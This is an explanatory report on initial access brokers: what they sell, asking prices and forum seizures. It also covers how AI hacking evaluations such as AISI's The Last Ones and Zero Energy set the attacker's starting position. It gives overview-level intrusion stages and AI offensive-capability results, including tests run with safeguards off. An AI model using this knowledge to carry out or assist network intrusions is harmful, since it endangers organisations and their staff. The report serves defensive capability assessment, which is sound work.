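# Initial access brokers and the starting point of AI hacking tests

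## How a network intrusion begins, and what it means to assume a breach

A network intrusion is an attack in which someone gets into an organisation's computer systems without permission and works through them towards a goal, most often money. Breaking in and profiting from the access are separate jobs, often done by different criminals. Initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the way in to others, many of them ransomware crews, who carry on the attack. Many tests of AI hacking ability divide the work similarly. They start with the AI already inside a simulated company network and measure only what it does next. The AI in such a test might represent a broker's customer, some other attacker, or no particular attacker. The terms needed to tell which are easiest to learn from a real attack.

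### One attack from entry to extortion

In early March 2025, someone logged in to an organisation's server over the internet using Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating a computer from a distance. They entered the correct username and password on the first attempt. *Cat's Got Your Files* (2025), by The DFIR Report, a group of analysts who publish detailed accounts of real intrusions, describes the next nine days.

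An attack normally begins with reconnaissance, the search for possible victims and for weak points that face the internet. The analysts found no trace of it here, and in ransomware attacks it often isn't aimed at a particular victim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency explain in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* that criminals gain most of their entries opportunistically, in bulk, and only later pick out the victims worth extorting. The login was the initial access, the step from outside the network to inside it. It gave the intruder a foothold, a working position on one server, to which they returned for over a week.

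Ten minutes after logging in, the intruder connected from that server to a domain controller, one of the machines that control all the others. Moving between machines inside a network like this is called lateral movement. The intruder used a second account with the highest ordinary level of privilege. The analysts saw no sign that its password had been stolen during the intrusion, so the intruder must have already had it. This is the main reason The DFIR Report concluded that the passwords probably came from a broker, though the analysts could not trace them and thought password-stealing malware or an old data breach was also possible.

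The intruder then created accounts with names that mimicked those already on the network (one was "administratr"), gave them high privileges, and did little more until the sixth day. That day the intruder copied sensitive files from shared folders to an outside site. On the ninth day, about 178 hours after the first login, the intruder deleted the backup jobs and ran Lynx, a ransomware program, on the backup and file servers.

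The final goal was extortion. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand payment for the key and usually threaten to publish what they have stolen. Deleting the backups prevents the victim from restoring the files instead of paying. This can put a mid-sized company out of business. KNP, a 158-year-old British haulage firm, collapsed with the loss of 700 jobs after attackers got in through one weak password, according to Tom's Hardware's *158-year-old company forced to close after ransomware attack* (2025). ITPro's *Hackers breached a 158-year-old company by guessing an employee password* reports that the attackers encrypted all the firm's data and locked its backup and recovery systems, and that the firm could not afford the ransom.

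Two usual stages of an intrusion hardly appear in the Lynx case. Credential theft means collecting more passwords, or their scrambled equivalents, from machines the attacker has reached. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the attacker's first account had. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* describes a case that included credential theft. In July 2025 a user looking for network-monitoring software downloaded a malicious installer from a look-alike site, and an IT administrator ran it. The intruders later copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from a domain controller, and took more passwords from the backup software and from the memory of other machines. They launched the ransomware after about 44 hours.

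Even there, the intruders did little to escalate their privileges, because the administrator who ran the installer already had rights over the whole domain. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how much of the work inside a network depends on which account the attacker starts with.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has a more detailed list in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, with fourteen headings from reconnaissance to impact. The headings classify methods more than they set out an order. The Lynx intruder was moving laterally within minutes, and attackers commonly repeat the middle stages several times. "Takeover" is a convenient word for everything from the foothold to control of the network or the final goal.

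### Accounts, privileges and remote logins

Companies with more than a handful of Windows computers usually join them into a domain, a group of centrally managed machines and accounts. Active Directory, a directory service that runs on the domain controllers, stores the accounts and controls what each can do on which machine. The accounts belong to ordinary users, administrators and automated services, according to the domain accounts page of MITRE's *Valid Accounts*.

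A domain user account is the ordinary employee's account. It can log in to a workstation and open the shared folders the job requires, and it can normally read much of the directory, which helps an intruder find out what else is on the network. A local administrator account has full control of a single machine, so it can install software, switch off protections and read passwords left in memory. In principle it has no power over other machines, but companies sometimes give many machines the same local password, and MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) lists this reuse of local account passwords as a way for attackers to spread.

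A domain administrator controls every Windows machine and account in the domain. An attacker with that account can put ransomware on all the machines at once, which is why so many attackers aim for it. They often get from domain user to domain administrator by exploiting permissions that overlap where they should not. For example, an ordinary account may have local administrator rights on a server where an administrator has logged in and left a password behind. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) warns of such overlaps between local, domain and cloud accounts.

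An account's value to an intruder also depends on the kind of remote access it gives. A VPN (virtual private network) is an encrypted connection that places a distant computer on the company's internal network. Someone with a stolen VPN login can reach internal machines from their own computer, but does not yet control any of them. RDP, the protocol behind Remote Desktop, gives them control of a company machine's screen, keyboard and mouse, with all the rights of the account in use. RDWeb is a web portal from which staff open remote desktops or single applications in a browser. The security firm Rapid7 surveyed five criminal forums for *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) and found that brokers advertised these three routes most in the second half of 2025. VPN and RDWeb access often came with a domain user account, and RDP access with either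 a domain user or a domain administrator account.

"Access to a company" can mean a network connection and an ordinary employee's password, or control of the whole domain. The Lynx intruder had something close to full control, so most of what a security tester would consider the hard part was done before the attack began.

### Why some criminals sell access and others buy it

The US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* describes an initial access broker as a person who specialises in gaining unauthorised access to organisations' networks and selling it to other attackers. It concerns Aleksei Volkov, whom a court in Indiana sentenced to 81 months in prison in March 2026. Volkov found weaknesses in company networks, worked out how to get in, and passed the access to others, among them the Yanluowang ransomware group. These attackers encrypted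 the victims' data and demanded ransoms, sometimes of tens of millions of dollars. When a victim paid, Volkov received a share. Prosecutors put the actual losses at over $9 million across dozens of attacks.

The trade in initial access developed as ransomware changed. According to the NCSC, ransomware mostly locked single devices before 2017. In 2018 the British agencies saw criminals turning to whole organisations, which could pay far more. An attack on an organisation takes many steps, and criminals began to sell these steps to one another as services. In an arrangement called ransomware as a service, some groups now write ransomware and run the sites where stolen files appear, and let affiliates use both. The affiliates carry out the intrusions and share the proceeds.

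Breaking into networks suits specialists because the methods work in bulk. A criminal who scans the internet for devices with a known flaw may find them at a dentist's office, a town council and a manufacturer. Few of these organisations are suitable targets for ransomware, and only a small proportion of those that criminals extort pay. Someone good at gaining access will soon have more networks than they could attack, and attacking them takes other skills and a good deal of patience, so the obvious choice is to sell the access.

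Buying access saves an affiliate the time spent on scanning and failed attempts. The affiliate can also choose a victim and doesn't need to know how to break in. Many buyers already have ransomware to use. eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*, a summary of Europol's yearly assessment of online crime, reports that more than 120 ransomware brands were active in 2025 and that they are widening their offers to attract affiliates.

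The sale of stolen access can leave a gap in an intrusion's timeline. The security firm PacketWatch investigated a Lynx case in which someone tricked a user into giving up an account in the spring of 2025, but nobody fully exploited it until mid-July. The firm attributes the delay to a broker who obtained the account and later sold it to a Lynx affiliate.

It is much harder to say how many affiliates buy access and how many break in themselves. The NCSC notes that brokers, online marketplaces and affiliates all gather entries, and that investigators struggle to tell which group did which part of an attack. Figures on methods of entry do not help much, because a stolen password looks the same in the logs whether the person using it stole it or bought it. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* attributes 43.9% of the incidents the firm handled in 2025 to valid accounts without multifactor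 login (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), and 24.6% to exploited software flaws. For the first quarter of 2026, Rapid7 put exploited flaws first, at 38%.

### Starting a test inside the network

Security firms have long done penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' networks on request to find weaknesses before criminals do. In one form, called assumed breach, the client gives the tester a position inside the network at the start, as if the first step of an attack had already succeeded. Lang (2024), in *Assumed Breach*, traces the design to two older kinds of test: external ones, where the tester starts with no logins and has to find a way in, and internal ones, usually run from a small device that the client plugs into its network. As companies got better at spotting intruders, testers had to move more slowly to stay hidden, and few clients could pay for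 months of stealth. Medin (2022), in *Assumed Breach*, also wanted the money spent on risks to the business rather than on slow and costly initial access. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) likewise says that entry can use up much of a test without showing whether the client would detect and remove an intruder. The firm still tests entry when a client mainly wants to know how exposed it is from outside.

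"Assume breach" also has an older, looser meaning, as an attitude to defence. Microsoft dates its own "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggests that a company that may already have intruders should consider putting more of its resources into detection and response, relative to prevention. A company can take this view and still test whether attackers can break in from outside. The rest of this report is concerned only with the test design, in which the attacker is given a position inside the network.

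Human testers have had to specify whom that starting position represents. Lang describes seven starting positions used at his firm, TrustedSec, and matches each to the threats it imitates. A laptop with an ordinary employee's domain login can represent a successful phishing attack, an abused password, a breach of the network's outer defences or a disgruntled worker. Control of a public web server would not fit the disgruntled worker. For the stealthiest version of the employee scenario, the firm asks for a real worker's machine and refuses a spare laptop with a generic account, because attackers learn a great deal from the traces of daily use. Lang does not list buying access from a broker as a threat. He sorts threats by how the entry happened, not by who carried it out, so a purchased foothold could fall under several of them.

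Tests of AI have adopted the assumed-breach design. Some take place in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. In Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), for instance, each AI model operates an attacker's machine in a controlled network. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they already have and which targets they will accept. The attacker might be an affiliate with money to spend and no preference among victims, a spy who must get into one particular ministry, or a teenager with no money and no criminal contacts.

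Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's chance of success, compared with what the same attacker could do without it. Because the comparison is with the same attacker, it needs a threat model. The chance of completing an intrusion is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of a takeover once in. Take an attacker who gets in one time in ten and, once in, finishes the job one time in five. Their overall chance is 2%. If AI raises the second figure to three in five and leaves the first alone, the overall chance becomes 6%, an uplift of four percentage points. For an attacker who has already bought a working foothold, the same AI raises the chance from 20% to 60%, an uplift of forty points. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic is not.)

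A test that begins inside the network assumes a 100% chance of getting in. It can show how well the AI carries out a takeover and, if the testers also measure people working without AI, the uplift at that stage. It doesn't measure the chance of getting in, which might be near 100% for some attackers and near zero for others, and which AI might itself change. Which attackers, then, does the result describe?

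## What access brokers sell and what it costs

What an access broker's customers start with depends on what is for sale. The best public evidence of that is the brokers' own advertisements, which security firms collect from criminal forums and count. The counts are fairly informative about the kinds of access on offer but much less so about prices, and they leave out an unknown part of the trade.

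### What a listing contains

Cyberint, a firm owned by the security company Check Point, studied four forums for its *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025). The report reproduces a typical listing, in which a familiar seller on a Russian forum offers access to an American corporation for $1,200. The buyer gets a remote desktop session with a domain user's account through Citrix, software that lets staff use company desktops and programs remotely. The seller also lists the company's industry, its revenue and the number of machines on its network. Other listings add the number of employees, the data the buyer could reach and the antivirus software on the machine.

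Sellers usually leave out the victim's name, because a company that recognised itself in a listing could shut the intruder out before anyone bought the access. Practice evidently varies, since the security firm ZeroFox reports in *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) that sellers often include company names, email domains or internet addresses.

Buyers probably look at revenue first, because it suggests how large a ransom the victim could pay. According to Cyberint, sellers usually copy the figure from a business directory such as ZoomInfo. Rapid7 warns that these figures come from the brokers' own online research and may be wrong. For example, a seller who broke into a small subsidiary but looked up its parent company would greatly overstate the victim's revenue.

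The antivirus field in a listing is the only hint many buyers get of the defences they will face. Almost 40% of the listings Cyberint studied lacked it. Of the 2024 listings that included it, 53% named only Windows Defender, which comes with Windows. But the broker may have missed other protections, and a product name doesn't show whether anyone at the company is watching the alerts.

Some of the most trusted brokers publish none of these details. They keep a post at the top of a forum saying they have access to sell, and buyers write to them privately. Outsiders may therefore know least about what the most reputable brokers sell.

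### Access types and privilege levels

Rapid7 found 530 threads selling access on five forums in the second half of 2025: 221 on DarkForums, 208 on RAMP, 53 on Exploit, 30 on BreachForums and 18 on XSS. The threads offered 29 types of access. RDP was the most common at 21.2%, followed by VPN at 12.8% and RDWeb at 11.2%. On DarkForums, the most common type was access through Fortinet products, a brand of firewalls and VPN gateways. BreachForums threads mostly offered the ability to run commands on a server.

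Rapid7's 530 threads included about 336 offers with a privilege level. Domain user accounts made up 42.9% of these offers, domain administrator accounts, which give the buyer control of the whole domain, 32.1% (108 accounts), and local administrator accounts 12.5%. The remaining threads presumably stated no privilege level, or offered access to which the Windows levels don't apply. If each account came from a different thread, about one thread in five offered a domain administrator account and a little over one in four offered a domain user account.

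These percentages also depend heavily on a few people. Two sellers posted 78.8% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed. If the firm analysed all 208 RAMP threads, those two posted about 164, nearly a third of the total for the five forums. One of them, Big-Bro, is probably also the "BigBro" who sold most of the Fortinet access on DarkForums. A change in what this seller had for sale could therefore look like a change in the market.

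Comparisons with earlier years are shaky too. Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025), which covers the second half of 2024, put VPN access first at 23.5%, followed by domain user accounts at 19.9% and RDP at 16.7%. That list mixes ways into a network (VPN and RDP) with privileges on the network (domain user accounts), and it covers only three forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. Cyberint, which monitored those three and RAMP, found more listings for RDP than for VPN in 2024, 316 to 192.

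Domain administrator accounts appeared in only 5.5% of sales in the 2025 study, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. In press coverage of the study, Hipolito (2025) made the access sound more powerful than it was, writing in *Most cyber attack brokers sell admin access from USD $500* that 71% of listings included administrator-level credentials. Rapid7 counts an ordinary domain user account as a type of privilege, so many of the 71% may have included no administrator rights.

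A single listing can also cover a great many companies. In July 2026 ZeroFox noted an offer of top-level access to firewalls at what the seller said were 3,197 companies in Mexico. Another seller offered roughly 1,200 Fortinet VPN entry points on Exploit. Each of these would count as one listing. The Mexican offer alone claims more victims than all the listings ZeroFox counted in the fifteen months from January 2025 to March 2026, which come to about 2,300. The number of footholds on sale could therefore rise while the number of listings falls. (The quality may differ as well. Full control of a company's firewall is not the same as an administrator's account on its domain, and the buyer may still have most of the takeover ahead of them.)

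Access brokers may be moving away from selling access to Windows networks. ZeroFox's *2027 Threat Forecast* predicts more listings for access to online business software and for stolen session tokens, which a browser holds after a user logs in and which let a thief skip the login. It also predicts that buyers will pay extra for access to suppliers that hold logins for many customers.

### Asking prices

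The average asking price in Rapid7's study was $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier. The firm took this as a sign that brokers were breaking into larger organisations and had become greedier. On RAMP, however, the average was only about $6,400, and Rapid7 notes that extremely high asking prices on DarkForums strongly affected the overall average.

Rapid7 does not say how many of the 530 threads listed a price. If all of them did, the average of $113,275 implies a total of about $60 million. If the 309 threads outside DarkForums averaged $6,000, close to the RAMP figure, they contributed about $1.9 million. That leaves about $58.2 million for the 221 DarkForums threads, or about $263,000 each. This estimate changes little if the other forums averaged $3,000 a thread, which would make the DarkForums average about $267,000, or $10,000, which would make it about $258,000.

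A few very high prices could raise the average asking price on DarkForums to about a quarter of a million dollars, even if the typical seller asks far less. For example, the average would be about that high if the asking price were $6,000 in 211 threads and $5.7 million in ten others.

The prices on DarkForums may be fantasy. The forum is relatively open to newcomers, and its management has a poor reputation. When the hacking group ShinyHunters attacked the forum and accused its owner of fraud, ZeroFox judged that the group was probably retaliating because the owner had scammed members and sold false data under fake usernames. That dispute concerned data rather than network access, but it is still a reason to doubt the forum's prices.

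The comparison with the previous year is also flawed because the earlier study covered neither DarkForums nor RAMP. Among the forums in both studies, prices rose about sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums, while XSS had too few threads for Rapid7 to analyse.

Cyberint's figures show, on a smaller scale, how an average can mislead. The average price of a listing rose slightly, from $1,979 in 2023 to $2,047 in 2024, while the share of listings under $1,000 grew from 41% to 58%. Most access was getting cheaper, but the share of listings at $10,000 or more also grew, from 4% to 7%, and pulled the average up. Even in 2023, the median price was only $1,000, about half the average.

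The average for victims' revenue has the same problem. It was $3.2 billion across Rapid7's study, but about $440 million on RAMP and $58 million on Exploit. In Cyberint's data for 2024, 60.5% of victims had revenues between $5 million and $50 million. ZeroFox found that victims with revenues of at least $100 million fell from 38.1% of listings in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. Most brokers' customers are probably buying access to fairly small companies, and the shift to "high-value targets" in the title of Rapid7's study seems to come largely from adding DarkForums to the data.

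ZeroFox's price ranges for each kind of access are more useful to someone who wants to know what a given starting position would cost:

| What the buyer gets | Typical price |
|---|---|
| VPN or Citrix login with low privileges | $100–2,000 |
| Domain user account | $500–5,000 |
| Local administrator account | $1,000–10,000 |
| Domain administrator account | about $8,200 on average |
| Access to a large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000 to over $100,000 |

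The price ranges overlap a good deal because the price also depends on the victim's revenue, country and industry, and on how likely the victim is to discover the intruder. An account at the highest ordinary level, like the one the Lynx intruder of March 2025 started with, might cost several thousand dollars, while an ordinary employee's login could cost a few hundred.

Basic access has become much cheaper. ZeroFox puts the average price of lower-tier access at about $1,427 in early 2023 and below $500 in the first quarter of 2026. It forecasts that the price will also be below $500 in the third quarter, and that domain administrator accounts will sell for about $8,000.

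Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) quotes the security firm Darkweb IQ, which saw the average price of access fall from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. The starting figure matches ZeroFox's to the dollar, so the two reports probably use the same data rather than independently confirming each other. However, ZeroFox describes that figure as the price of lower-tier access, while Darkweb IQ describes it as the average for access in general.

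The premium for better access is also unclear. A domain administrator account at $8,000 costs at least sixteen times as much as basic access at $500. Yet ZeroFox also reports that high-value access sells for about 2.5 times the price of lower-tier access. The second comparison uses medians and may sort listings by the size of the victim instead of by privilege. Either way, "high-value" does not reliably mean control of a domain.

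Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in prices to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of passwords from infostealers, malware that collects the logins saved on a victim's computer. Whether AI could lower prices much further depends on how much of a broker's work it can do. SANS, which trains security staff, reports an average offer of about $671 for 2025, while Rapid7's average for the second half of that year is almost 170 times as high.

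### Asking prices and actual payments

These are all asking prices. An outsider usually can't tell whether a thread ended because someone bought the access, the victim noticed the intruder and changed the passwords, or the seller gave up. Some sellers hold auctions, where the listed price is only the starting bid. ZeroFox says that access to the largest organisations is often sold through public auction or private negotiation.

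Cryptocurrency payments are the closest thing to a record of completed sales, because anyone who knows who owns the accounts can trace them on a public ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, found that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about the same as in 2024. SANS puts the 2020 figure at around $1 million.

This allows a rough check on Rapid7's average. If all 530 of its threads listed a price, the sellers asked for about $60 million in six months, more than four times what Chainalysis traced to all brokers in the whole year. If only half did, the total would be about $30 million. Chainalysis expects its figure to grow as it identifies more accounts, and it surely misses some payments. Even so, buyers probably paid only a small part of what the sellers on DarkForums asked.

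Chainalysis does not report how many sales make up the $14 million, so we can't work out a typical price from it. Brokers also buy from one another, so the total may include two payments for the same foothold. Some of the other buyers have aims besides ransomware.

Some brokers take a share of the proceeds instead of a fixed price, which leaves no purchase price to record. Volkov, the convicted broker, took a share of the ransoms, and Rapid7 saw similar revenue-sharing offers on RAMP. Such an arrangement could let an attacker with little cash but a good reputation obtain access.

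### Seized forums and private sales

A criminal who pays a stranger for access has no legal remedy if the password doesn't work. Forums reduced this risk by keeping sellers' histories and by offering escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the access proves genuine. One forum, XSS, had run for nearly two decades and had over 50,000 members. Police arrested its alleged administrator in Kyiv and allege that he made more than €7 million from the role, according to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026).

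French and Ukrainian authorities and Europol seized XSS on 23 July 2025 (ZeroFox, *Major Cybercrime Forum Disrupted by Law Enforcement*, 2025). RAMP was seized in January 2026, and LeakBase, another forum, went down in March (Pogorelec, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, 2026). BreachForums has closed and reopened several times.

Forums that shut down often come back, but users trust them less. Gibson (2026), in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises*, reports Check Point's finding that successors can copy a forum's branding without inheriting its administrators or its members' reputations. Changing administrators is also risky. Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, reports that after a BreachForums database leaked in late 2026, investigators concluded that someone had copied it on 11 August, the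 day a new administrator took over.

Public listings have become scarcer. ZeroFox counted about 620 in the first quarter of 2025 and 370 in the first quarter of 2026. The firm thinks ransomware activity is very unlikely to have fallen, and suggests that brokers have moved their sales to private channels. It notes that the share of listings mentioning encrypted or private messaging tools rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, with the messenger Tox mentioned most often. It also thinks some ransomware groups have started to obtain access themselves, which would reduce listings too.

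The move to private channels is plausible, but the dates don't fit the simple explanation that the seizures caused it. ZeroFox's quarterly counts, starting in the first quarter of 2025, were 620, 449, 425, 458 and 370. Of the total decline of 250, 171 came between the first and second quarters of 2025, before the seizure of XSS. BreachForums was offline from mid-April to late July that year, which may explain some of that early drop.

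Counts of private offers don't show where brokers went after the XSS seizure either. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts, published by Chainalysis, rose from 646 in January 2025 to a peak of 1,127 in June, fell to 460 in November, and partly recovered to 675 in January 2026. If brokers had moved from XSS to the channels Darkweb IQ watches, the count should have risen after July. Perhaps they moved to channels that no security firm can see. Check Point found that brokers' average weekly posts fell from 471 before the seizure to 339 afterwards, but Gibson notes that Check Point's data cannot establish where the sales went.

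The firms count different things. For the second half of 2025, Rapid7 found 530 threads and ZeroFox 883 listings. Check Point's 339 posts a week would make about 8,800 in six months, a total that is perhaps so high because it includes repeated posts that the others leave out. Darkweb IQ's private offers come to about 4,400. Each series may be a fair guide to changes in what its firm watches, but none measures the size of the market, and adding them together would count many offers more than once.

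Both buyers and sellers remained in the trade after the seizures. RAMP's administrator, who calls himself Stallman, confirmed the loss of his forum in a post on XSS, which was running again by then. He wrote that he would not build another forum but would keep buying access to large organisations, according to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026). In July 2026, ZeroFox found Big-Bro, who had posted a large share of RAMP's listings, auctioning VPN access that probably affected 300 companies.

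## Where AI hacking tests place the attacker at the start

A broker's customer may start with a low-privilege VPN login or with control of a whole domain. The AI in a hacking test may start with either of these, or with only a network connection and no login. Summaries of the results often describe the starting point with a phrase such as "initial network access", which is vaguer than most brokers' listings. The phrase can cover several separate things, and testers can supply some of them without the others.

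### Six parts of a starting position

A starting position has six parts: network location, accounts held, machines controlled, tools supplied, information given and defenders present.

An attacker's network location determines which machines they can send traffic to. Someone who plugs a small computer into a network socket in a company's meeting room has only a location inside the network. A stolen VPN login provides a location and an account, but not control of a machine. The Lynx intruder of March 2025 started with a location, two accounts and control of a server.

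The attacker's starting point heavily affects how much work remains. An attacker given only a location must still find a first password or a vulnerable machine, a step they could skip if they started with an ordinary employee's account.

Tools include hacking software, any internet connection and the AI model itself. Testers usually cap how much the model may read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a larger allowance often lets it get further. They also tend to switch off the model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. A criminal using the public version may therefore have a weaker tool. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

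The information an attacker starts with can be a one-line goal or the target's entire source code. Defenders are on the list even though the attacker doesn't hold them, because an employee's password is much more useful on a network that nobody watches.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run three exercises that start the attacker in different places. Two of them, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, are cyber ranges, and the third took place on AISI's own cloud platform.

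| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AISI's cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | Inside a company network | Inside, through a setup error | Inside the platform |
| Accounts | Not specified in the results posts | None | An ordinary researcher's |
| Machines | Not specified in the results posts | More access to internal systems than intended | A developer's virtual machine |
| Tools | Kali Linux and other hacking software | No internet; the models built some tools themselves | A commercial coding agent or a purpose-built one |
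| Information | Explicit direction to attack | A high-level goal | Set goals; source code in one part of the exercise |
| Defenders | None, and no penalty for setting off alerts | Automated controls, but no security team | The platform's real monitoring systems |

### "The Last Ones"

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four subnets, or sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which involve reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). The AI has Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hundreds of security tools, and some other hacking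 software.

AISI's tests measure what an AI can do after it has gained initial access, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's own wording is less clear. It writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its ranges "begin at the point of initial network access", which on its own could mean either that the attacker is already inside or that getting inside is the first task.

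AISI's phrase still gives only the attacker's location. It could mean a network connection without a login, or control of an accountant's workstation. AISI's posts on the results don't specify the starting accounts or machines, and refer readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the range. Credential theft is one of the steps, so the AI presumably has to find at least some of the passwords it needs. But the headline result alone doesn't show whether it started with an employee's privileges.

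Descriptions of the goal also differ. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes it as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, whereas AISI describes an attack that ends in full network takeover. Within the range, these may well be the same point, but for real criminals they often differ, because a thief can extort a company with stolen files alone, while someone who wants to encrypt every machine needs much wider control.

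In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the models to get further with a higher limit.

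Three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps, which raised the overall average to 22. The seven that failed averaged just under 18 steps, a little more than half of the attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security reports that in a later round, GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had finished it before, including the earlier Mythos Preview.

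Ten attempts per version are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, luck alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as six and three more than a third of the time. The doubling from 3 to 6 would therefore be weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

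AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), next tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to make its weights available. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's supervision. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model of the previous month, and step 28.5 for the best American models. By then, four models whose developers keep the weights private had finished the range, the two strongest in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

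Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack. Even a single success matters, because an attacker can try again. AISI estimates that a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did rather badly. At those prices, a failed attempt costs less than most logins on sale. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might also alert the victim and lose the attacker the foothold, which can't happen in The Last Ones.

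AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", with the condition "where access to a network has been gained". AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range has no defenders and it had deliberately built in a guaranteed route to the goal.

The same post contains something close to a threat model. AISI warns of attackers who "direct and provide network access to models". Here, a human obtains the access and leaves the rest to the AI. That human could be an affiliate who bought a login, a hacker who broke in personally, or a disgruntled employee. AISI doesn't specify which.

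### Zero Energy and an accidental foothold

AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a route through it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that the two OpenAI models reached the goal every time a run finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never reached it.

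GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively, at a cost of $168 and $429. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Luck is unlikely to explain results this consistent, but their meaning depends on where the models started.

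Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error in AISI's test gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI judged that the error had effectively turned the test into an assumed breach.

This foothold is unusual, more like that of someone who has taken over a network device, or plugged one in, than that of someone who has stolen an employee's password. It is a hard place to start in one respect, because the attacker must get a first account. But the error also spares the attacker some of the work of getting through the outer defences, and the success rate doesn't measure how much. AISI plans to separate the two problems by running tests that start inside the next version of the range and others that start outside it.

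The models had no internet connection, so they could not look up newly published flaws or download extra software. Instead, they ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Working offline made the test harder than a real attack, since attackers normally have internet access, but the test was also easier because no security team was watching. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but its results show little about whether the models could stay hidden for 15 hours from people looking for them.

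The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this leaves fewer ways in but also less to search. Real users would also matter for the starting position, because an attacker who begins without an account could exploit their habits of leaving passwords in files, staying logged in to servers and answering messages.

### A researcher's login on a real system

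*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* specifies the starting position much more exactly. It describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested the models on a copy of its own research platform that held no real data. The imagined attacker had a researcher's ordinary permissions and a shell (a window for typing commands) on a developer's virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. The goals were to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

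AISI's staff used the models in three ways. They gave a coding agent the platform's private source code and asked it for a security review. They let an autonomous agent probe the running system from an ordinary researcher's position. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

The source code review produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Both approaches that probed the live system found the same important weakness. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens.

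The amount of information varied greatly within this exercise. Someone who steals a researcher's password doesn't necessarily get the whole platform's source code, although a real researcher might be able to read it, so the autonomous agent's result is the better guide to what a thief could do with the login. The source-code review better represents a well-informed insider, or the defenders themselves, for whom AISI intended the exercise.

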